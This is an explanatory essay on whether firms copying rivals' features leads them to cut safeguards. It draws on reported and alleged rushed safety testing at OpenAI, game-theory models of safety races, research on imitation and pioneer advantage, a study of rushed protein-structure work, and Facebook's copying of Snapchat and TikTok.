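# Does copying rivals' features lead companies to weaken AI safeguards?

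## The claim and what would show it to be true

When a technology company releases, or merely announces, a feature that people like, its rivals tend to release a close equivalent. Most of this feature imitation is harmless. But critics and plaintiffs claim that in the AI industry, the fear of falling behind makes companies release products sooner, or with weaker protections, than they would have chosen without a rival.

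Suppose a company launches a chatbot that remembers everything a user has told it. Executives at a competing firm worry that users who switch will never come back. Their firm is developing its own version, and the safety review needs six more weeks, but they ship it in two. If the remaining four weeks of review would have caught a fault that later hurts someone, the rush to copy the feature has caused harm.

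Testing this claim requires defining three terms. A safeguard is a test, restriction, default setting, monitoring system or staffed process meant to prevent harm from a product. Corner-cutting means releasing a product with fewer or weaker safeguards than the company's own process, staff or earlier practice called for. By this definition, a company that has never reviewed its products can release a dangerous one without cutting corners. A platform shift is a change in the main product through which people use computing or media, such as the switch from desktop computers to phones, and it can move users and profits to new companies.

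The claim is then a chain of four links:

1. A rival releases or announces a feature.
2. Executives believe that the feature marks a platform shift.
3. Their company releases its own version earlier than it had planned, or on looser terms.
4. The safeguards on that version are weaker than they would otherwise have been.

Social scientists call checking such a chain within a single case "process tracing". In an abstract reproduced by BetterEvaluation, James Mahoney says the method is used to establish that an initial event took place, that an outcome followed, and that the event caused the outcome. Causation is nearly always the hardest of the three to establish.

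### What would count as evidence

Release dates are the easiest evidence to get, and they are better for disproving the claim than for proving it. If a company fixed its launch date before anyone there knew of the rival's plans, those plans did not determine the date. A close match in time is much weaker evidence, because companies working from the same research often arrive at similar products around the same time. For example, OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* describes complaints from November 2025, which allege that chief executive Sam Altman learned that Google would unveil its Gemini model on 14 May and ordered OpenAI's launch for 13 May. That would be preemption, meaning an early release to get ahead of a rival that has not yet released. The one-day gap is consistent with the allegation,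 but it could also be a coincidence.

The best evidence of what executives believed is what they wrote to each other at the time. According to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*, slowing ChatGPT traffic and the fear of losing customers to Google led Altman to send staff a "code red" memo in December 2025, which put projects such as advertising on hold. The memo is evidence that OpenAI feared a rival. Whether executives believed a platform shift was under way is less clear, since OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company does this whenever it wants everyone on one topic. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reported that Google's new model hurt ChatGPT less than Altman had expected, but an exaggerated fear can still move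 a launch date. Messages in which executives treated the rival's feature as a minor annoyance would count against the claim.

Showing that a release came early requires both the old schedule and the new one. The evidence in the code red case doesn't allow that comparison. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 days after the memo, but Fidji Simo, who runs its applications business, told reporters that the launch was not a direct result of it, according to Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. Some employees reportedly wanted a delay, but to develop the model further, which is little evidence about safeguards either way. For GPT-4o, a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal cites three people familiar with the matter, who said that safety staff felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol to meet a May date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had sent out invitations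 to the launch party before the testing began. This is good evidence that safety staff were pressed for time, but it does not establish that the date had moved or that Google was the reason.

To tell whether a firm has weakened its safeguards, we can compare them with its earlier practice. OpenAI gave evaluators six months with GPT-4 and later sometimes less than a week with newer models, according to a Financial Times report retold in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Calendar time is a rough measure, though, because a team that has automated its tests may get through more in a week than it once did in a month. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* recounts that OpenAI's spokesman conceded the launch was stressful for the safety team but denied that the company cut corners. A list of planned tests that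 nobody ran, or a written objection that an executive overruled, would be much stronger evidence than a short schedule.

Evidence of weak safeguards can also appear without any sign that a rival was involved. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes staff emails that raised worries about poor monitoring of new models during testing. If the worries were right, they are evidence about the safeguards, but connecting them to a competitor would require more evidence.

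Rarely, a single passage covers nearly the whole chain. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a suit over a user's death, alleges that Altman, "facing competition from other AI companies and fearing OpenAI was falling behind", overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. Florida's attorney general makes much the same accusation, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. These are allegations by people trying to win a case. Complaints with the same story may also rest on the same few witnesses, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

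### Other things that could explain a weak safeguard

A company might want people to spend as much time as possible with its product, whatever its rivals do. The lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, who died after long conversations with ChatGPT, shows how easily this motive can be confused with the desire to beat rivals. The family alleges that OpenAI put continued engagement and session length above the user's safety, while their lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether the company rushed a dangerous version to market "to try to win the AI race". Both could be true, but a company that wants engagement for its own sake would build the same product without any competitors, while one acting out of fear of a rival would not. The same question applies to Meta's companion chatbots.

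Some leaders also loosen restrictions because they believe in loosening them. An executive who regards content rules as censorship could remove them without any pressure from a rival. The signs would be that he objected to the rules before any competitor moved, and that he went further than the competitors did. A sincere belief in early release works similarly. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi as saying in February 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab" and that one has to "get it out and test it with people". Someone could hold that view of testing with no competitor at all, although it is also a convenient view for a company in a race.

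Honest misjudgement is hard to rule out. Neural networks are difficult to interpret, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that an overconfident company may underinvest in safety without deciding to. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* gives two possible explanations for the GPT-4o launch. Either the company accepted risks for commercial success, or its managers honestly thought the safety concerns were overblown. Knowing what staff told the managers beforehand helps to distinguish the two, but not completely, because a manager can hear a warning and sincerely disagree with it.

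Finally, the problem may be one that nobody yet knows how to fix, so more weeks of review would not have helped. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that researchers have found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models, though some insiders think one exists. The lack of a solution explains the flaw but not the decision to ship the product, since a company can always keep it in the lab. Competition also doesn't always override caution. Employees told Mills they fear executives will put profits first, but the article also reports that OpenAI adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases and that Anthropic delayed training a model to improve security.

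### Why a lost user might stay lost

Executives' fear of losing users makes sense only if users don't return as easily as they leave. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) defines the two main reasons economists give for thinking they may not. A product has direct network effects if each user benefits more from it as more people adopt it, as with telephones. It has indirect network effects if the benefit comes through a related market, as when a computer with more owners has more software written for it. Switching costs are what a repeat customer must spend again to change sellers, such as the effort of closing a bank account or the hours needed to learn another program.

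Network effects can tip a market toward one product. People join the product they expect others to join, so the one that seems likely to win does win, and early events can decide the outcome for a long time. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) describes how whole markets get locked in to early choices and how firms compete hard at the start for later market power. Some economists dispute how often this happens in practice, but Klemperer thinks those economists are probably a minority.

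How far any of this applies to a chatbot depends on the feature. Direct network effects are weak for private conversations with an AI, because one person's conversation doesn't improve when other people have them too. They should be stronger for a feed of AI-made videos that friends share. A chatbot that has stored two years of someone's history creates a switching cost. This makes existing users less likely to leave for a rival's new feature, so companies compete mostly for people who have not yet settled on a chatbot.

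Releasing before rivals does not always bring a first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting gain in users or profit. Askell and colleagues note that companies that release later can benefit from free use of the leader's research, better knowledge of the market, and clearer regulation. Where these benefits outweigh the gains from being early, companies have less reason to trade safety for speed.

### Two games with different remedies

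If the first-mover advantage is real, whether two companies cut safeguards depends on what each gains by cutting, given what the other does. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, explain it with two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Both going to the first shop is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second. Neither friend has a dominant strategy, which is a choice that is better for a player whatever the other does.

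Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the payoffs below in *Against racing to AGI* to represent a view they reject, that states should race to build human-level AI. Here, two companies replace the states. Each cell lists Company A's payoff first, and the numbers show only how each company ranks the outcomes.

| | B keeps its safeguards | B cuts them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguards | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
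| A cuts them | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its safeguards, A does better by cutting its own (4 against 3). If B cuts, A still does better by cutting (2 against 0). The same is true for B, so both cut and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept their safeguards. This is the prisoner's dilemma, one form of a race to the bottom, in which every firm releases early or cuts safety although all would do better if none did.

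Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states looks more like this:

| | B keeps its safeguards | B cuts them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguards | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A cuts them | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A should keep its safeguards if B does (10 against 2) and cut them only if B cuts (1 against 0). There are two equilibria, one good and one bad, and no dominant strategy. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic tests for AI systems, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

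In the second game, trust can be enough for A to keep its safeguards. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B keeping its safeguards. Keeping its own is then worth 10*p* to A, and cutting them is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should keep them whenever *p* is above one in nine. Inspections that catch most but not all cheating could provide that much confidence, as could a public promise from B to keep its safeguards as long as A does. In the first game, keeping is worth 3*p* and cutting is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is higher for every probability, so A would cut even if it were certain that B would keep its safeguards.

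So the first game needs a change in the payoffs, such as a fine on any company that cuts its safeguards. A fine of less than 1 leaves cutting dominant. A fine between 1 and 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where companies will keep their safeguards if they trust each other to do the same. A fine above 2 makes keeping safeguards dominant. Liability for harm and customers who refuse unsafe products also make cutting less attractive. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason why drug companies, which also profit from speed, have not raced to the bottom on safety is that regulation, lawsuits and the market penalize them for their failures. Lowering the payoff for cutting alone would help too. When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower it from 4 to 3, cutting is no longer dominant.

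It is not obvious which table fits consumer chatbots. In the second table, mutual restraint has a high payoff because the racers share a danger: a war or an uncontrolled AI would ruin both states. A chatbot that harms a teenager mostly hurts people outside either company, so the first table fits better unless courts or regulators make the company pay for the harm. But companies meet again with every release, and Askell and colleagues note that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma behave more like a stag hunt, because a firm that cuts corners today can expect retaliation later. Executives may also be wrong about which game they are in. If they believe that a rival will cut corners no matter what, they will do the same under either table. A formal model from 2026 covers releases driven by that kind of fear of missing out.

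## 1973 to 2010: why firms copy rivals and release products early

Economists have long noticed that firms in the same industry often make the same move at about the same time. In an early explanation, Knickerbocker (1973) argued in *Oligopolistic reaction and multinational enterprise* that a firm often invests in foreign factories because a rival has just done so. His argument applies to an oligopoly, a market with so few sellers that each one's profit depends noticeably on what the others do.

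Suppose that firms A and B dominate their home market, and A opens a plant abroad. B can't tell whether the plant will be profitable. If it is and B has stayed at home, A may gain lower costs or new customers, and B could be behind for years. B can protect itself against this by opening a plant too, because the two firms then succeed or fail together and neither falls far behind.

Head, Mayer and Ries (2002), in *Revisiting Oligopolistic Reaction*, put Knickerbocker's insurance explanation into a formal model and found that it works only if firms are sufficiently risk-averse. Suppose B earns 60 if it follows A abroad, whether or not A's plant succeeds. If B stays at home, it earns 20 if the plant succeeds and 110 if it fails, with equal probability. Staying at home is worth 65 on average, so a risk-neutral firm, which cares only about average profit, stays. A firm that is risk-averse enough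 follows, giving up 5 in expected profit to avoid the chance of earning only 20. In Head and colleagues' model, a rival's move abroad makes a risk-neutral firm less inclined to go.

So whether a firm copies its rivals depends partly on how its executives feel about risk, or how the firm treats them. An executive who would lose their job for missing a platform shift, but not for joining a trend that faded, has a reason to copy rivals even when doing so loses money on average.

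Some evidence suggests that whether firms follow their rivals depends on how many competitors they have. *Oligopolistic Reaction and Foreign Direct Investment* compares two American industries and finds that firms responded to rivals' foreign investments in tires, an oligopoly, but not in textiles, which was more competitive. Two industries are a small sample, but the few leading AI companies look more like an oligopoly.

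### Copying out of ignorance and copying out of fear

*Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts theories of business imitation into two groups. In information-based theories, firms follow others that they believe are better informed. In rivalry-based theories, firms imitate competitors to keep up with them or to reduce competition with them.

The two motives should lead to different behavior. A firm that wants information should copy whoever seems best informed, including companies in other markets that pose no threat to it. It should copy most when its own evidence is poor, and stop if the leader's product fails. A firm that fears a rival should copy its closest competitors. It may do so even if its own research suggests the feature is worth little, because matching the feature stops the rival from using it to win customers.

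This distinction matters for safeguards because the motive affects whether a firm sees waiting as useful or harmful. A firm that copies out of curiosity learns more each week a rival's product is on the market about whether people want it and what goes wrong with it, while a firm that copies out of fear believes it is losing users during that time. A company that copied a feature was therefore not necessarily in a hurry.

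If several companies copy each other for information, treating a rival's launch as evidence that a design is sound, they may all adopt a design that none of them has examined closely. This creates correlated risk, meaning that their products tend to be unsafe for the same reasons and therefore at the same time.

Copying out of rivalry does not always make competition fiercer. Leahy and Pavelin (2003) argue that domestic rivals may match each other's foreign investments because this makes it easier to collude in the market where they compete. Firms that have stopped competing hard have less reason to rush. *Reconceptualizing imitation* (2023), a review of the research, challenges the common assumptions that imitation is easy, that weak firms do it and that uncertainty encourages it.

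### Racing to be first

Economists modelled competition for patents to explain why firms rush. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) describes a family of these models that includes Glenn Loury's from 1979. In these models, firms pay for research, and breakthroughs arrive at random. Spending more makes a breakthrough more likely at any given moment, but past spending doesn't improve a firm's chances, so no firm ever pulls visibly ahead.

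If two firms' breakthroughs arrive at rates *a* and *b*, the first firm wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). With equal rates, each has a one in two chance. A firm that spends enough to double its rate raises its chance to two in three, which gives its rival a reason to spend more too. If the rival also doubles its rate, each firm's chance returns to one in two and both have spent more, although the discovery comes sooner. Each firm ignores how its effort lowers the other's chances, so too many firms may enter the race. These models can explain wasted money, but they assume that the invention is equally good whoever makes it and whenever it comes, so they can't explain how a race could make the product worse.

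Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's 1985 model of preemption comes closer to the problem. Two firms can adopt a new technology that becomes cheaper to adopt over time, and the first to adopt earns extra profit until the other does. If adopting first is worth 10 in month 12, 7 in month 9 and 4 in month 6, while adopting second is worth 4, both firms would like to be first in month 12. But if one firm plans to adopt then, the other does better by adopting in month 11, so the first should aim for month 10, and so on. This stops at month 6, when competition to be first has reduced the value of leading to that of following.

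In that model, the firm itself pays more if it adopts the technology early. When a company releases a poorly tested product, some of the resulting harm can fall on its users instead, so the company has less reason to wait and may release even earlier.

How early a firm releases a product depends on how much it gains from being first. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) draws the main arguments for and against moving first from Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery's 1988 review. A first mover may stay ahead in technology, tie up scarce assets, for instance by signing long contracts with the only good suppliers, or benefit from customers' switching costs. But later firms can use the pioneer's technology at lower cost. Technology and tastes may also shift, and the pioneer may be slow to invest in response.

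### How often pioneers stay ahead

In 1993 the evidence seemed to favour pioneers. Much of it came from PIMS, a database in which businesses reported on themselves. Pioneers in the database had an average market share of 29%, and almost half of them led their markets. Golder and Tellis saw three serious problems with these data. The database left out firms that had not survived, and it relied on one person in each business to say whether that business had been a pioneer. It also classed a business as a pioneer if it was "one of the pioneers", even if it was not the first to enter the market. Fifty-two percent of businesses described themselves that way, sometimes several in the same market.

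Golder and Tellis used articles and books, preferably those written while each market was young. They defined a pioneer as the first firm to sell in a new product category, and a failure as a brand that had stopped selling in the category. They looked at 50 categories, but their main figures cover the 36 for which they could identify the pioneer. They also examined "early leaders", the firms with the largest market share when the category began to grow quickly.

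| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

Chux sold disposable diapers 11 years before Pampers, and MITS sold personal computers six years before IBM. On average, the early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. The early leaders' average market share is very close to the figure for pioneers in the PIMS data, so Golder and Tellis suspect that successful latecomers had come to remember themselves as first.

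The choice of categories probably doesn't explain the result. Twelve of the 36 came from a list of brands that had mostly stayed on top for 60 years, and another seven had famous pioneers, so the sample leaned towards success. The definition of a category is a bigger problem. Xerox was a latecomer to office copying but could be called the pioneer of a more narrowly defined market. Golder and Tellis also measured market share rather than profit. A pioneer that earned monopoly profits for five years and then disappeared may have been a good investment.

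Later work suggests the answer varies by product. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* finds that pioneers do better where customers care more about variety and worse where they care more about quality, although it has data on those preferences for only 12 categories. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) describes how a latecomer can win by innovating, as Gillette did when it overtook Star, the pioneer in safety razors.

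These findings should reassure an executive who is afraid of launching six weeks after a rival. The early leaders entered their markets years after the pioneers and did well because, in Golder and Tellis's view, they committed large resources to building the market. But most of the categories were household goods such as shampoo and canned milk, which have negligible network effects. The findings also don't measure what executives believe. If managers learn about pioneers from the companies that survived, they will overestimate the reward for being first, and that belief can hurry a launch even though it is wrong.

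### Shipping first and fixing later

Firms usually have to choose between improving a product and releasing it early to gain more time on the market. Morris Cohen, Jehoshua Eliashberg and Teck-Hua Ho analysed this trade-off in a 1996 model of product development.

In a simplified example, a product can sell until month 24, and every month of development adds $1 million to its monthly profit. Releasing it after *t* months earns *t*(24 − *t*) million dollars in total, which is highest at *t* = 12. If the firm expects sales to end in month 16, perhaps because a rival's product will take over, the best release date moves up to month 8 and the product is a third less developed. If the product can still sell until month 24 but the firm learns to improve it twice as fast, total profit doubles for every release date. Month 12 is therefore still best, and the firm releases a better product that month.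 Cohen and colleagues found more generally that faster development always leads to better products, but not necessarily to earlier releases.

Customers notice speed and features long before they notice security. This point is central to *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), an influential essay by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson. He argues that software is often insecure because the people who could protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails.

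Anderson's explanation starts from the features of software markets that make early leads last: network effects, switching costs, and programs that are expensive to write but almost free to copy. Where one firm is likely to take most of the market, entering quickly is extremely important. Anderson therefore thinks that what he calls the Microsoft philosophy, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", is perfectly rational in many such markets. A company still trying to win also needs other firms to write programs for its system. Strict security makes their work harder, so the company leaves it out and lets users deal with the resulting problems.

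Customers could punish firms for neglecting security if they could see it. Anderson illustrates the problem with an example from the economist George Akerlof. Half the used cars in a market are worth $3,000 and half are worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer $2,000, the owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the price drops to $1,000. Similarly, people who can't tell a secure program from an insecure one won't pay extra for security, so a firm that needs to save a month will be tempted to cut security work.

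The essay is mostly reasoning and examples, but one example is close to a natural experiment. When an American bank customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. Anderson is more pessimistic about outside testing, because a vendor that pays for the evaluation of its own product can shop around for the evaluator who asks the fewest questions.

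Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang formally modeled the "fix it later" approach in *Sell First, Fix Later*, which appeared as a working paper in 2003 and in a journal in 2006. The paper's key assumption is that a patch, like the software itself, costs money to write but almost nothing to copy. A software firm therefore pays for a patch once, however many customers it has, whereas a carmaker that recalls a model has to pay for every car.

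In a much simplified form, releasing early pays if

*n*(*g* − *l*) > *K*

where *n* is the number of customers, *g* is the extra profit per customer from releasing early, *l* is what the remaining bugs cost the firm per customer in refunds and lost goodwill, and *K* is the cost of writing the patch. Suppose that *g* is $2, *l* is 50 cents and *K* is $300,000. With 100,000 customers, the left side is $150,000 and the firm should wait. With a million customers it is $1.5 million, so the firm should release now and patch later. The break-even point is 200,000 customers. A larger market makes a buggy release more attractive, even though more people will encounter the bugs.

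The result depends on who pays for the damage. If the bugs cost each customer $3, the firm in this example bears only a sixth of the harm. If a court made the firm bear the full cost, *g* − *l* would be negative and early release would be unprofitable whatever the size of the market.

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents a model in which a monopolist releases software later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. Customers benefit from having useful software sooner, and a monopolist may not take all of that benefit into account. When the model has two firms, the one whose product is more valuable to customers releases it earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, then invests more in patching.

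In this model, competition leads firms to release products earlier and less finished, but customers may still be better off. This argument is much stronger for security holes, which a patch can close before attackers reach most customers, than for faults that injure people, because a patch can't undo an injury. It is also weaker when a fault harms people who never chose the product and got no benefit from having it early.

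There is also evidence that competition makes vendors fix security flaws faster. Several vendors' products often share the same flaw, and the number of vendors varies from flaw to flaw. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, used this variation to study how competition affects the time vendors take to release a patch. They found support for an effect both from rivals in the same market and from vendors in other markets whose products had the same flaw. A vendor in another market doesn't compete for the same customers, but its patch may make a slower vendor look bad. The study covers only repairs after release, so competition could still make the original product worse.

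### What racing did to the quality of science

The best direct evidence that racing lowers quality is more recent and comes from biology. Hill and Stein studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional structure of proteins. These scientists compete to publish first, often without knowing who else is working on the same protein, and a public database scores the quality of every structure in a way they can't manipulate.

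In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist chooses how long to work on a project, *m*, to maximise

*e*<sup>−*rm*</sup> · *P* · *Q*(*m*) · [*πθ*₁ + (1 − *π*)*θ*₂]

Here *P* is the importance of the project, *Q*(*m*) is the quality of the work, and *π* is the chance of finishing first. The winner gets a share of credit *θ*₁ and the loser gets a smaller share *θ*₂. The first term discounts later rewards. More time improves quality but lowers the chance of winning, so scientists stop sooner when a competitor is more likely or when the gap between the two shares is larger. Important projects attract more competitors, so under this model the most important work will be the most rushed and the worst done.

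The main sample has 20,434 structures. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's importance by predicting its citations from facts that scientists knew beforehand. Proteins at the 90th percentile of importance were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished the structures of the more important proteins about two and a half months sooner, and those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

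Important proteins may be harder to work with, but difficulty doesn't seem to explain the whole quality gap. Adjusting for protein size shrinks the gap by only about 10%, though size doesn't capture every difficulty. Structural genomics groups provide a better check. These publicly funded teams aim to map many proteins, publish only about a fifth of their structures, and care less about being first. If difficulty explained everything, the gap would be just as large for their work, but it was much smaller. The difference between these groups and other scientists implies that competition lowered the quality of important structures by about 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by more than four months. Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a conservative estimate because the genomics groups may feel some competition too.

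Structures that actually ended up in a race, however, were hardly worse than the others. Hill and Stein argue that actual races are a noisy measure of the competition scientists feared, since someone can rush because of a competitor who never appears. They therefore used whether a protein is human as a stand-in for expected competition, because human proteins attract more interest. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and Hill and Stein estimate that this led to about two months less work and a drop in quality of 0.2 standard deviations. Those effects are large for such a small difference in racing, so other explanations, such as some other peculiarity of human proteins, are hard to dismiss. The comparison with the genomics groups is more convincing.

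In an experiment, Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that a competitor was either very unlikely (below 10%) or very likely (above 90%). Among the 309 who responded, those told a competitor was unlikely planned to spend 17 months on the project, while those told one was likely planned to spend 11. The second group's score on a list of quality checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower. In a larger survey across other fields, competition also shortened the planned work in every field and reduced the checks in nearly all of them.

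The scientists were describing imaginary projects, and they may not like to admit that they would skip checks. Taken at face value, though, their answers suggest that people in a hurry shorten the schedule much more than they reduce checking. This is another reason not to treat a shorter schedule as proof of weaker safeguards.

Hill and Stein found that later scientists recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, measured by the best version of each structure eventually produced. But improving a structure usually means repeating the experiment from scratch, and the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. They estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Fixing structures later is much less efficient than fixing software later, because one software patch works for every user.

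Hill and Stein would expect the same pattern in other fields where people agree on which projects are valuable, coming second carries a heavy penalty, and less time means lower quality. For companies, a popular feature that a rival has just released meets the first condition, but whether the other two hold depends on the product. The penalty for coming second doesn't have to be total. In an earlier paper on the same field, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams who lost a race got less attention but were only 2.6% less likely to publish.

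For a time, structural biologists avoided the problem by not competing with a team once it had grown crystals of a protein, which was often the hardest step. This custom became too difficult to enforce as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained, and biologists became secretive about what they were working on.

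## 2011 to 2021: social media companies copy each other's features

Unlike structural biologists, social media companies never had a custom of leaving a rival's project alone. Snapchat, an app for sending photos that disappear after viewing, launched in 2011, and Facebook released an imitation called Poke the next year. Snapchat turned down a $3 billion takeover offer from Facebook in 2013, and Facebook released another imitation, Slingshot, in 2014. Both imitations failed (Ingram 2016, *Facebook Shows Its Snapchat Envy as Instagram Launches Stories*).

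Instagram, which Facebook had bought in 2012, then copied Snapchat successfully. On 2 August 2016 it released Stories, a feature Snapchat had introduced under the same name about three years earlier. Both versions let people combine photos and videos of up to ten seconds into a sequence that disappears after 24 hours. Instagram's head of product, Kevin Weil, admitted to copying the idea and expected many other apps to do the same. He compared Stories to the hashtag, which spread from Twitter to other platforms.

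Instagram's chief executive, Kevin Systrom, was a little more defensive. In *Instagram's CEO Talks Copying Snapchat* (Rao, 2017), he pointed out that cars from different makers all have wheels and windows, and nobody calls that copying. By April 2017 Instagram Stories had 200 million daily users, while all of Snapchat had 166 million. Launching Stories three years after Snapchat did had done Instagram little harm, probably because it already had 600 million users, who could post Stories without persuading their friends to change apps.

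Twitter was less successful with its own version of Stories, called Fleets. It released Fleets worldwide in November 2020 and shut it down in August 2021 because the feature had not attracted new people to post as the company had hoped.

| Original | Copy or close equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat Stories, 2013 | Instagram Stories, August 2016 | About 3 years |
| Snapchat Stories, 2013 | Twitter Fleets, November 2020 | About 7 years |
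| TikTok (US launch), 2018 | Instagram Reels, 2020 | About 2 years |
| Meerkat and Periscope, March 2015 | Facebook Live, August 2015 | 5 months |
| Clubhouse, March 2020 | Twitter Spaces, first test in December 2020 | 9 months |

A lag of several years doesn't look like panic, but a company can ignore a feature for years and then rush to copy it. To find out whether executives were afraid, we need to know what they told each other.

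### What Facebook's executives wrote about copying

In July 2020 a US House antitrust subcommittee released a collection of internal Facebook emails. The Zuckerberg Files (2020), an online archive, lists nine sets of messages involving Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, eight of them from the first four months of 2012. Internal Tech Emails' *Mark Zuckerberg* reproduces one thread entirely about copying.

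On 30 March 2012, after meeting the founders of Renren, a Chinese social network, Zuckerberg told senior staff that Chinese companies cloned products quickly, and that the clones were worse at first but caught up as their markets matured. Renren already had its own versions of Pinterest and Tumblr. He said Facebook was moving "very slowly" by comparison, and that speeding up might "prevent our competitors from getting footholds". Zuckerberg had both of the usual motives for imitation. He was learning from Renren, which posed little threat to Facebook, and he wanted to use the lesson against companies that posed a greater one.

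His colleagues mostly agreed. One explained that copying takes less effort because the copier skips the experiments that failed. He added that copying could hurt Facebook's reputation and scare off the developers who built on its platform. Mike Schroepfer, who led engineering, called himself a fan of "fast-follow" and listed six ways to speed up. One was to relax "strategic/org taxes", meaning the demands that other parts of the company made on product teams. His examples were "growth, revenue, si, legal, etc."

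This suggestion is the closest link in the thread between copying and weaker safeguards. Legal review can stop a harmful product, and "si" may stand for site integrity, the work of keeping abuse off the platform. But it was one of six suggestions, and the thread shows no sign that anyone acted on it. Most of the delays that staff complained about had nothing to do with safety. One employee regretted that animations for a messaging product had taken about six engineer-weeks while WhatsApp was winning users with an ugly interface and reliable message delivery. Another wanted Facebook to copy competitors far more aggressively but insisted that it keep a consistent privacy model and change its core systems slowly.

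Other emails concern the purchase of Instagram. In February 2012 Facebook's finance chief, David Ebersman, asked whether the aim of such deals was to neutralize a competitor, acquire talent or improve Facebook's own service. Zuckerberg answered that it was both to neutralize a competitor and to improve Facebook, then wrote that he "didn't mean to imply" that the purchase would be meant to prevent competition, according to a report excerpted on Slashdot. When Systrom asked an investor whether Zuckerberg would "go into destroy mode" if he refused to sell, the investor replied "Probably" (BNN Bloomberg, 2020).

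These emails became evidence in *FTC v. Meta*, the lawsuit in which the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook, since renamed Meta, of buying Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg testified in 2025 that the FTC's lawyer had mischaracterized his email. He said Facebook had been building its own camera app and he wanted Instagram because it was better at that. In another message from the case, which the Tech Emails Files list under a photos app, Zuckerberg wrote, "I get that your team has issues, so fix them and ship the app." He was pressing the team to release the app, but he also told them to fix the issues, which aren't identified in the quoted line.

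The emails are good evidence that Facebook's leaders feared small rivals and wanted to move faster because of them. They are poor evidence about safeguards, partly because the antitrust investigators who requested them weren't investigating content moderation.

### Reels and the shift that Zuckerberg missed

On 18 November 2025, Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). He found that Meta had no monopoly because it competed with TikTok and YouTube as well as with Snapchat. He did not need to decide why Meta bought Instagram, and the safety of Meta's products was not at issue. But his account of how the apps came to resemble each other is one of the most thoroughly documented histories of companies copying each other's features.

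TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 with a feed of short videos that an algorithm picks to suit each viewer's interests, whether or not the viewer knows the people who made them. The judge found that it soon put "enormous competitive pressure" on Meta, which responded with a close equivalent called Reels, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021, "copying TikTok to keep users on Meta's apps". YouTube added Shorts. TikTok told Australian regulators that the three products were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable". TikTok also borrowed from its rivals, adding messages and tools for finding friends, and the head of Facebook suggested to employees that TikTok might be the one trying to catch up.

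This was a real platform shift. By January 2025, posts from friends made up only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. Reels made up most of their time on Instagram.

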